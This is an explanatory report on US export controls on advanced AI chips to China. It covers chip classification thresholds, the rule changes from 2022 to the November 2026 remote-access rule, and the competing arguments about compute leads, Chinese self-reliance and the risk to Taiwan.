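# Export controls on AI chips and their effects on Chinese AI development and domestic stability

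## AI chips, computing power and export controls in brief

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a government licence to sell the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Other controls cover the machines and memory that Chinese firms would need to make such chips themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the controls aim to keep the American lead in advanced chips and AI while slowing China's development of competing capabilities, including those for defence and intelligence. The United States has changed the rules several times since, most recently in November 2026, and not always to make them stricter.

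### What an AI chip does

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Building and using the model both require multiplying and adding such numbers an enormous number of times. AI chips do thousands of these operations in parallel, while an ordinary processor does only a few at once. The best known are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, which are still called GPUs because they descend from graphics processors. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same work. Engineers rate these chips in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. People in the field call this computing power "compute".

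New AI chips cost more than old ones but do more computation per dollar. Nvidia's H100 came out in 2022 at about $34,000, six times the price of the company's 2016 flagship, but it does seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. A developer limited to older chips can still compute, but needs more money and electricity to do the same amount of work. Epoch AI also found a median gap of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it (frontier models are those at or near the highest general capability in the world at the time). Cutting a country off from new chips should therefore harm it gradually, as the chips it already owns become outdated.

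No single chip can train a large model in useful time. A job that keeps 10,000 chips busy for three months would keep one chip busy for 2,500 years, and the weights of a large model do not fit in one chip's memory. Developers divide the model and its training data among thousands of chips, which exchange intermediate results over fast links throughout the run. Slow links leave chips idle until those results arrive, which lengthens training.

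Adding chips has been the largest source of growth in training compute. An Epoch AI analysis in *How AI Chips Are Made*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, attributes about 40% of the growth to larger numbers of chips, 33% to longer training runs and 27% to better chips. A developer restricted to inferior chips by export controls can therefore make up part of the gap by using more of them for longer, if it can get enough chips and the power to run them.

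### Training, inference and the H100-equivalent

Training builds a model by adjusting its weights, and inference is running the finished model for users. Training a frontier model takes thousands of closely linked chips working in step for weeks or months. Inference involves millions of separate small requests, each of which needs one server or a handful, and the servers can be in different cities. A scattered collection of modest data centres may therefore be nearly useless for training a frontier model but still serve many customers.

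Inference has its own bottleneck, memory. A chatbot first reads the user's whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes its answer one word-fragment at a time, and the chips must fetch the model's weights from memory again for each fragment, so memory speed limits how fast it can write. The two stages differ enough that Nvidia has designed a system, Rubin CPX, with separate chips for each. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* cites it as an example of how the same peak FLOP/s can yield quite different amounts of useful work.

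The distinction matters for policy because training compute limits how capable a country's best model can be, while inference compute limits how many people and firms can use it. Inference compute therefore also limits diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy. The historian Chris Miller raised the possibility, in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), that Chinese firms might keep building excellent models but struggle to deploy them at scale. Models that "reason" at length before answering make this more likely because they use more compute per question.

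Chips differ so much that a simple count of them means little. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses any stock of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed:

H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many such operations as an H100, so one million TPUv7s come to 2.3 million H100e. That example is from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments. By January 2026 the world total had passed 15 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. (American regulations use a related score, total processing performance, which also takes account of the bit length of the operations.)

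Epoch AI calls the H100e an imperfect proxy because it relies on specifications on paper. Its *AI chips* reports that the world's compute grew 2.6 times over a year, by the count of 8-bit operations. Over the same year, the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times on an index that also weighs memory and communication between chips. Two countries with equal H100e could therefore differ a good deal in what they can run.

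### From design to data centre

The supply chain starts with design. The American companies Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the world's AI chips, and Huawei is the main Chinese designer. Chips designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon made up 96% of global compute capacity in the last quarter of 2025, according to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. The paper takes this as a sign of how much capacity American firms control, but the figure also includes Nvidia chips in Chinese data centres. The figure does show that Washington has direct authority over the companies whose chips nearly everyone wants.

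Most of these designers own no chip factories. They send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. China's main equivalent is the partly state-owned Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). American controls have restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, so Huawei builds its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain. Because TSMC is a foreign company, American leverage at this step is indirect and depends on what TSMC buys from the United States.

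Much of what TSMC buys is equipment. The most complex piece is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, which cost over $100 million each. SMIC would have received its first in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure. Miller thinks SMIC would have bought many more and might by now have been the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. That is a guess, but it does seem that SMIC has to use an older generation of lithography without EUV.

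A few firms also dominate the market for the machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. According to the American Action Forum, the United States accounts for 41% of the value added in chipmaking equipment, and Europe and Japan for 24% each. Equipment is probably where the United States and its allies have the most leverage, so long as they act together. Japan and the Netherlands adopted controls similar to the American ones soon after October 2022.

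An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. HBM is the most expensive component of the chip. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it and ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the processor in a single package. Epoch AI judged HBM to be perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production worldwide in late 2025. The United States imposed export controls on HBM sales to China in December 2024. Miller wrote that, as of mid-2025, Huawei obtained most of the HBM for its AI processors from abroad, by purchase or by smuggling. China hopes to get HBM domestically from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which cannot buy EUV machines either.

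The finished chips go into servers, alongside ordinary processors, storage and networking gear, and the servers go into data centres, which house, power and cool them. An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, and a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so a site with 100,000 such chips needs about 200 megawatts. The United States has little control over buildings and power stations in China, but it has more over data centres elsewhere because their operators need American chips. A Chinese company can rent those chips and use them from its own offices, an arrangement known as remote access.

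### What an export control is

Most export controls require a seller to get a government licence before shipping a listed product to a listed destination. AI chips fall under the rules for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) describes how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues these licences and keeps the Commerce Control List, which specifies controlled items by technical description. Some licence requirements depend instead on the buyer or the intended use. For instance, sales to a firm on BIS's Entity List may require a licence even for goods that others can buy freely.

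The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. Departments that disagree can take the case through a series of committees to the cabinet secretaries, and then to the President. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the system's legal basis, sets criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation.

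A licence requirement can work like a ban, depending on the policy officials apply when they review applications. They refuse nearly all applications under a "presumption of denial" but may approve many under "case-by-case" review. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that in January 2026 BIS moved certain AI chips for China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review with strict conditions. The chips still needed a licence, so a list of controlled chips would not show the change.

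The controls apply to foreign companies through the foreign-direct product rule. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* set two tests for an advanced chip made outside the United States. First, the chip must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant where an essential piece of equipment is itself such a product. Second, those involved must know that the chip is going to China, another listed country, or a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. A chip that meets both tests is subject to American law, and its seller must check whether the sale needs a licence.

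US export controls can apply to a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer, even if no American company is party to the sale and the chip never enters the United States. Because the factory contains American machines, TSMC needs permission from Washington if the chip is powerful enough to be on the US control list. BIS applied this rule to Huawei in 2020, covering any firm that used American technology, software or equipment to produce chips for it, and has since extended it to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in general. Its latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

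The controls work only while there is no good substitute for the American technology. Fergusson and his co-authors note that when buyers can find a comparable product elsewhere, controls can fail and American firms can lose business. This is why the US government has put so much effort into persuading the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar controls.

### Two causal chains

The case for the chip controls can be put as three claims, each depending on the one before:

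1. The rules leave Chinese developers with less compute than they would otherwise have.
2. With less compute, those developers are slower to build frontier models.
3. Slower progress on Chinese frontier models gives the United States a strategic gain, military or economic.

Smuggling, remote access and chips made in China all weaken the claim that the controls limit Chinese compute. The claim that less compute slows Chinese models rests largely on "scaling laws", the observed tendency of models to improve as developers train them with more compute. American officials considered these trends when they drafted the 2022 rules, but critics doubt that the trends hold as strongly as the policy assumes. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese compute but points out that they did not stop DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, from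 releasing a highly competitive model at far lower cost than its American rivals. The release is good evidence against the expectation that the controls would stop Chinese AI, but weaker evidence against the claim that they slow it, since nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with more chips. The size of the strategic gain depends on how long any American lead lasts and what the United States does with it.

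A separate argument starts inside China and concerns what its leaders want:

1. AI becomes capable enough, and spreads widely enough, to take over many Chinese workers' jobs.
2. The loss of those jobs threatens social stability.
3. China's leaders, fearing unrest, become less eager for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work.

Evidence that Chinese leaders fear unrest would not by itself show that they are reluctant to pursue AGI. The argument linking the two is that the Chinese Communist Party, which does not face competitive national elections, relies on performance legitimacy, meaning that people accept its rule because it delivers rising living standards and order. Mass unemployment would threaten both. But leaders who fear unemployment could restrict layoffs or pay for retraining and welfare while still pursuing AGI,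 particularly if they believe the United States will build it regardless.

Inference compute connects the two arguments. If the controls leave Chinese firms able to train good models but short of the chips to run them widely, those models will displace fewer workers, and Beijing will have less reason to fear where AI is heading.

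## Why the United States restricts AI chips, and the case against it

People defend the chip controls on several grounds, some of which call for different policies. Officials must identify each buyer to keep chips out of weapons programmes, but keeping American AI ahead of Chinese AI requires them to limit how many chips reach China, whoever buys them.

### Military and surveillance uses

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave much of the official case in a speech on 16 September 2022, a few weeks before the first controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he spoke of preventing competitors from using American technologies "against us or their own people", which covers both weapons and domestic repression. He cited Russia as an example, where he said allied restrictions earlier that year had forced the use of dishwasher chips in military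 equipment. He concluded that export controls could wear down a rival's forces over time, as well as prevent it from acquiring new technology.

This justifies controls on AI chips only if the chips are useful for weapons or surveillance and officials cannot tell civilian buyers from military ones. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay from mid-2025, disputes both points. It argues that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military, and that American officials misunderstand "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of sharing technology between industry and the armed forces. On this view, no military-linked firm would send sensitive data to a rented data centre abroad, because no government would allow it.

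The Chinese military does seem to want the chips, though. Although it criticizes the controls, *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) mentions a report on hundreds of cases in which Chinese military entities sought advanced Nvidia chips. (Daniel Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, ITIF, a think tank whose supporters include corporations.) Attempts to buy chips don't show how many arrived or how they were used. But a weapons laboratory probably needs far fewer chips than a frontier AI developer, so smugglers might supply it fully even while the country as a whole runs short. Military use is a good reason to have some control on AI chips, but a weaker reason to restrict an entire country's supply.

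### As large a lead as possible

Sullivan gave a broader reason in the same speech. The United States had previously followed what he called a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He rejected that approach for advanced logic and memory chips, saying "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

A sliding scale lets China buy better chips every year as American chips improve, so the gap stays about the same, while a fixed limit makes the gap grow with each new American generation. A fixed limit makes sense only if a bigger lead is worth more than a small one, and in 2022 the reason to think so was AI. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) quotes Miller, who says "the real cause" of the controls was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in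 AI.

Supporters disagree about why the lead matters. The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed forecasts of rapid AI development, expects a race to superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at all cognitive tasks), and its *Why America Wins* concludes that "it all comes down to compute". RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes an economic case. China's best models may score nearly as well as American ones on tests, but the United States owns far more chips, and RAND expects that advantage to matter greatly for transforming the economy and for shaping which AI products the world uses. This argument would hold even if Chinese developers matched the best American model.

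### Why chips are the point of control

An AI developer needs compute, algorithms and data. Nick Brown, co-founder of the think tank Center for Technology and Statecraft, argues in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* that compute is the "most governable" of these. Sastry and co-authors gave the standard explanation in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Large stocks of chips are detectable because they sit in big buildings that draw a lot of power. Chips are also excludable, since a seller can withhold a physical object, and countable, so a government can set a limit and check it. Algorithms are harder to detect, withhold or count. For example, an engineer can memorize one and take it to a new employer.

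According to the Cairo Review essay, this idea first spread among people worried about the dangers of advanced AI in general, including misuse by terrorists. Around 2021 and 2022, the focus moved to China. Former staff of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, brought the idea to the White House and the Commerce Department. The essay argues that this shift was a mistake because it turned a tool for stopping terrorists into one used against a country whose companies are among the world leaders in AI.

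Chatham House makes a more technical objection, that hardware controls cover a shrinking share of what makes models better, because developers can now improve them by managing memory better, training on synthetic data (text that other models generate) and running finished models more efficiently. This is partly right. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given capability, so China will eventually reach that capability even with poor chips. But American developers can use the same methods on more chips, particularly when a Chinese company publishes them. Efficiency gains therefore defeat a policy of keeping a particular capability out of China permanently, but do much less harm to a policy of keeping China behind.

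Chatham House also proposes limits on the compute available for training powerful models, restrictions on which queries users can run and at what scale, and identity checks on cloud customers. Most of these measures depend on the chip controls, because a cloud company achieves little by turning away a customer who can buy and run the same chips.

### Buying time

Some people who want AI development to go more slowly also want stricter chip controls. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI developer Anthropic, makes the case for both in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which Qian discusses at length in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. If American developers are six months ahead, they can spend up to six months testing a dangerous new model or fixing its faults before a Chinese project catches up. If they take longer, Amodei writes, projects associated with the Chinese Communist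 Party that have not slowed down "will pull ahead". Chip controls are a way to lengthen the lead, which would give American developers more time for this work.

Chinese models are about six and a half months behind the best American ones, but *China’s AI runs on American chips*, an article by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on global problems, argues that China could not keep up without American help. It concludes that if the United States can withdraw some of that help, it may be able to slow its own AI development when doing so would otherwise look reckless.

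Qian, a research scholar at the research organisation GovAI, isn't convinced that anyone would ever use the lead to slow down. People she met in Washington told her that tighter controls would make the United States comfortable with doing so. When she asked them how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer. Judging by the policies, she thinks the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, has used much the same figure for the lead to argue for speed. 80,000 Hours quotes him saying that America is "only six to nine months ahead", so every month counts. A lead of months can be used to argue for either slowing down or speeding up, and chip controls don't determine which a government will choose. American developers can also widen the lead by moving faster, but that uses up the time for safety work that the lead was supposed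 to provide.

Supporters also hope that a large lead would bring China to the negotiating table. The Cairo Review essay quotes a proponent's plan of "isolating our worst adversaries" until they are better off accepting the same bargain as everyone else. The essay predicts a "rude awakening" for anyone who tries this on a great power. It also blames the controls for blocking an international safety regime, which it thinks could not work without China, and notes that China presented its own network of AI safety organisations in Paris in February 2025. The controls damage trust, but "blocking" may be too strong, since Trump and Xi Jinping met several times in 2026 while the controls were in force. It is very hard to know in advance whether a weaker China would concede more or refuse to talk until it had caught up.

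### Selling chips to keep China dependent

The main rival strategy is to sell China the chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that strict bans would only speed up China's drive for technological self-reliance, according to *AI bust hurts Chinese stocks far more than GDP* (2026). Supporters of this view got much of what they wanted in December 2025, when President Trump decided to license sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip a generation behind the company's best.

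Castro explains how the dependence works. Chinese developers used to write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which made it costly for them to switch to another company's chips. Every sale kept a developer on that platform and kept its money away from Huawei. When American rules made the supply unreliable, Chinese firms began to invest in chips and software that no foreign government could take away. In Castro's view the controls have caused delays and extra costs in China but are helping to create a stronger competitor. (How far they have actually sped up Chinese chipmaking is a separate empirical question.)

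Another argument against the controls is that chip companies fund research from revenue, so lost sales in China could mean worse American chips later. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models a scenario in which American firms first lose 10% of their Chinese revenue, then all of it as Washington extends the controls to every kind of semiconductor. ITIF warns that this would reduce research spending and skilled employment.

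The end of that path goes far beyond a policy aimed at AI chips and the means of making them. The model also assumes that the United States does not use the foreign-direct product rule, so companies in other countries can pick up the lost sales, but the United States does apply that rule to advanced AI chips. The model is more useful as a warning about total decoupling than as an estimate of what the chip controls cost.

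A bigger difficulty for the dependence strategy is that Beijing may not cooperate. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that by late 2026 China had in effect blocked imports of the H200 to push companies towards domestic chips, although traders were said to hold a large number of H200s in Hong Kong. Castro himself notes that Chinese agencies and industry associations often oppose a return to American suppliers even when Washington allows it. He sees this opposition as damage done by the controls, but it is also a reason to doubt that lifting them would restore the old dependence. Chinese officials have good reason to avoid dependence if Americans openly describe it as future leverage.

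From this point of view, renting chips to Chinese developers may work better than selling them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a note from a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, considers a scenario in which Trump channels Chinese demand through the largest American cloud companies. Chinese developers would then use American chips without owning them, so Washington could cut off their access later, and Chinese customs officers could not stop the chips at the border. But the developers would have the compute in the meantime, which people who want the largest possible American lead are trying to prevent.

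### Chips as a bargaining tool

A government can also bargain with chip controls. Chatham House complains that both recent administrations have treated advanced chips as a valuable asset to restrict or bargain with, without asking how long they will stay valuable. It also points to the harm from changing course. Trump scrapped Biden's worldwide chip rule in May 2025 and later relaxed controls on the H200, while members of Congress pushed for tighter ones. Companies and governments in Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands have to plan years ahead around US policy.

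The November 2026 rule on remote access shows how hard it is to separate security motives from bargaining motives. The Commerce Department issued it just as Trump set off to meet Xi in Shenzhen. The news report *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings. The department said Chinese companies should not be able to evade existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries. The two leaders appeared largely to avoid AI trade at the summit, so if the rule was meant as leverage, it had no obvious result.

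The goals also conflict. Washington can bargain with a control only if it is willing to lift it, and the more American officials value a large lead over China, the less willing they should be to do that.

### How timelines change the answer

Much of this dispute depends on when very powerful AI will arrive and what happens when it does. Sullivan and Tal Feldman asked in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 whether AI would accelerate towards superintelligence or "plateau for an extended period". According to Brookings, they argue that superintelligence would be hard to imitate quickly, so if it is achievable, the United States should tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain.

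Brookings agrees that timelines matter and comes down on the other side. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. If superintelligence is close and requires the best chips, delaying China by a few years could let American firms get there first and gain a permanent advantage. The strictest controls would then make sense.
2. But AI progress has reached a plateau. Scaling "seems to have hit a wall", and improvements now come from useful applications such as coding tools.
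3. So a few years' delay is unlikely to decide anything permanent.
4. Meanwhile the controls shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese chips take their place, while Chinese developers release good models anyway.
5. The United States should therefore loosen the controls.

The second step looked doubtful when Brookings published it in February 2026 and looks more doubtful now. In November, 80,000 Hours compared Chinese and American models across dozens of tests and found the Chinese ones at the level American models had reached six and a half months earlier. American scores must have kept rising since the spring, after the supposed plateau, or the Chinese models would have caught up by now. During 2026 Anthropic also built Claude Mythos, which 80,000 Hours calls the first AI model to raise serious national security concerns.

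Brookings is right that developers have changed how they use their chips. According to estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Qian cites, pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, took 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and was projected to fall to 7% by late 2026. Post-training, which develops particular skills in a model that already has general knowledge, was projected to rise from about 5% to 55% over the same period. The developers moved their compute to another stage of training, which would be surprising if compute had stopped helping.

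AI companies use coding tools, which Brookings treats as mere applications, to build their next models. Rhodium Group calls this recursive self-improvement and describes it as a spectrum. At the far end, models would build their successors without human help, which Rhodium says is not yet possible "but may be nearing". This doesn't prove that superintelligence is close, but it removes Brookings's main reason for thinking it isn't.

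Even if Brookings was right about the long run, RAND's economic argument would still apply, because a country that cannot count on a sudden breakthrough needs chips to put ordinary AI to work. But over a longer period, the machines that make chips matter more than the chips, which go out of date. Brown says that China imported about 90 immersion lithography systems (the generation before EUV) a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, he thinks China could approach or even reach parity with the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade. Someone who expects advanced AI to take a long time could reasonably worry less about H200 sales and still want to stop the sale of lithography machines.

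Rhodium Group has estimated how much American policy could change the compute available to Chinese firms, including all they rent, relative to the compute installed in the United States. In its looser scenario, Washington allows the managed renting described above. In the tighter scenario, Washington enforces the rules on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

| Rhodium Group's scenario | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
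|---|---|---|---|
| Looser, transactional policy | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter, enforced controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Tighter controls give a larger advantage in every column. But Huang and Castro would object that the columns are not independent of the policy, because tighter controls make Chinese chipmaking grow faster. The worst case for the controls pairs the looser policy with slow Chinese growth and the tighter policy with fast growth. The American advantage in 2030 is then fivefold under both policies, so the controls have gained nothing by that date. In 2027, they still produce a twelvefold lead, compared with sevenfold under the looser policy. Someone who expects a decisive breakthrough in the next year or two should therefore favour tight controls even if the critics are right about Chinese self-reliance. For someone thinking about the 2030s, whether the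 critics are right is probably the most important question.

Rhodium considers the fundamental question to be whether the first country to achieve full recursive self-improvement would gain a decisive lead or whether the effects would be gradual. If they are gradual, a rival that gets there a year later loses a year's benefits but can still catch up, even if the breakthrough comes soon.

### Does cutting China off endanger Taiwan?

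Some critics think the controls make war more likely. People have long hoped that Taiwan's dominance in advanced chipmaking acts as a "silicon shield", deterring an invasion because it would cut China off from chips it needs. An article on Lawfare, a national security law site, suggests that export controls may be weakening this shield because they have already cut China off from the best Taiwanese chips. The Cairo Review essay describes a more direct danger. If Beijing came to believe that American companies were close to AGI and were using Taiwanese chips to build it, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not.

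One reply is that China still has a great deal to lose from a war. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and modelled both a shock in Taiwan and a broader decoupling. The controls apply to a narrow class of advanced chips, while Chinese factories use chips of every kind. After four years of controls, China evidently still has economic reasons to avoid a war, though we can't tell from a single estimate whether those reasons used to be stronger.

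The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry, and that China would gain little by capturing the rest because so much of the expertise belongs to a small number of engineers. China's own chip factories would suffer less disruption. For AI, the main effect would be that everyone lost Taiwanese production, which the United States depends on for its lead. The economic damage Epoch AI estimates would strongly deter a Chinese leader who cared mostly about the economy, but one who feared losing a race to AGI might accept it to stop the other side.

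Export controls probably strengthen this motive by widening the American lead and leaving China with less to lose if Taiwan's chip factories are destroyed. They did not create it, since American companies would be using Taiwanese chips with or without the controls. The effect is largest if Beijing expects AGI soon and thinks it would be decisive, which is also when the controls are worth most to Washington.

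Other writers look for ways to make dependence a reason for peace. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) suggests that a Dutch lithography machine might deter a war over Taiwan better than aircraft carriers or nuclear weapons. *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, urges Washington to use America's reliance on Taiwan to make a business case for stability, both in Beijing and at home. That case would be easier to make in Beijing if Chinese AI companies could also buy Taiwan's best chips.

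## What the rules cover, from 2022 to the end of 2026

The United States controls only AI chips that score above certain limits, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed new chips for China that score just below them. Most of the rule changes up to 2025 were responses to those chips. The biggest change of 2026 concerned Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries.

### How a chip is classified

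BIS rates AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which it works out from the manufacturer's own specifications:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length of the operation

The formula doubles the number of multiply-accumulates because each consists of a multiplication followed by an addition. Manufacturers usually advertise a speed that already counts both, so one can multiply that speed by the bit length to get the TPP. Nvidia's H100 performs up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' guide to the latest rule, gives the same figure. The H100 is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so the score is the same. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,368.

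A company could easily get round a limit on TPP alone by splitting an H100 into four smaller chips, each with a TPP of 3,958, for the buyer to wire together. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor dies in square millimetres. The H100's die measures 814 mm², so its density is about 19.4, and splitting the chip into four would not change that. The H20's die is the same size but its TPP is much lower, so its density is only 2.9.

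Since October 2023 the regulation has covered any data-centre chip that meets one of these tests:

- a TPP of at least 4,800, whatever the density
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

Chips with a TPP below 4,800 and a density below 5.92 fall into a lighter tier, and sellers can sometimes ship them after notifying BIS. The H100 meets every test easily. The H20 meets none of them, but its TPP is only 32 points short of 2,400 and its density is just under 3.2, so Nvidia evidently designed it to stay under the limits.

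### Rules and the chips designed around them

The original rule of 7 October 2022 covered a chip only if it had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. Nvidia soon began selling China the A800 and H800, which did AI arithmetic about as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. The slower links made little difference to buyers who did not need thousands of chips for one job.

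BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap a year later by dropping the link-speed test and adding one for performance density. Nvidia then needed a licence to sell the A800 and H800, so it replaced them with the H20. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP but faster memory, which neither TPP nor performance density measures. It was therefore poor for training but good for inference.

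In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a licence too. BIS can impose such a requirement without changing the published thresholds by informing a company that a particular product poses too great a risk. In July officials said they would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. The licence requirement stayed in force, and only the government's policy on approving applications changed.

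Nvidia then wanted to sell the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip with about half the performance of its flagship B300 at about half the price. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report by IFP, a think tank that opposed the sale, estimated that the B30A would be more than 12 times as powerful as the H20. A training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally capable cluster of B300s. Developers already link thousands of chips together, so they could largely make up for the B30A's lower speed by buying about twice as many.

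IFP calculated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026 if it allowed no exports and stopped all smuggling, but only about 4 times as much if Nvidia could sell the B30A, a Blackwell chip. The first figure overstates the effect of a ban. When IFP assumed that smugglers would still get 4% of American chips into China, the advantage fell to about 12 times, still three times the advantage with B30A sales. The Trump administration never agreed to sell Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

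### The terms for selling the H200

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell. It has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, nearly seven times the H20's. The US government takes a 25% charge, which it collects as an import duty, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. TSMC makes the chips, Nvidia brings them to the United States for inspection, customs officers charge the duty, and the chips then go on to China. They probably take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

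The licensing terms followed on 15 January 2026 in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which doesn't mention the 25%. The rule moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, so BIS seems to have set the TPP limit just above it. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 has a TPP of 36,000, well over the limit.

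The seller must also certify that its exports will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users. Total sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States since the chip came out. This cap is loose for a chip that has sold well in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, for instance, it could send 500,000 to China.

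An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment to check that the chips are what the seller says they are. Military users may not buy the chips or use them remotely, and the buyer must screen its customers to prevent this. If the buyer rents the chips out, the seller must give BIS a list of users from China and seven other countries. These checks on users depend heavily on information from the Chinese buyer, which American officials would find hard to verify inside China.

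More than ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, received approval to buy the chips, according to The Indian Express, though Beijing held back most of the imports. The new policy applied only to chips going to China and Macau. A Chinese company seeking to buy H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial, but could apparently rent the same chips from a Malaysian company without approval.

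### Renting chips under the November 2026 rule

BIS moved to stop this with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. The rule has been in force since 19 November 2026, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. Oddly, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had both ordered and written the rule. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about whether to issue it.

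The main provision requires suppliers to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that they know will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. "Chinese" includes any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever it operates. Companies from Macau and from other countries under American arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran, also count towards the total. One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so access to 758 H100s exceeds the limit.

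| Chip | TPP | Number that exceeds the rental limit | How BIS reviews sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | Presumption of denial |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | Presumption of denial |

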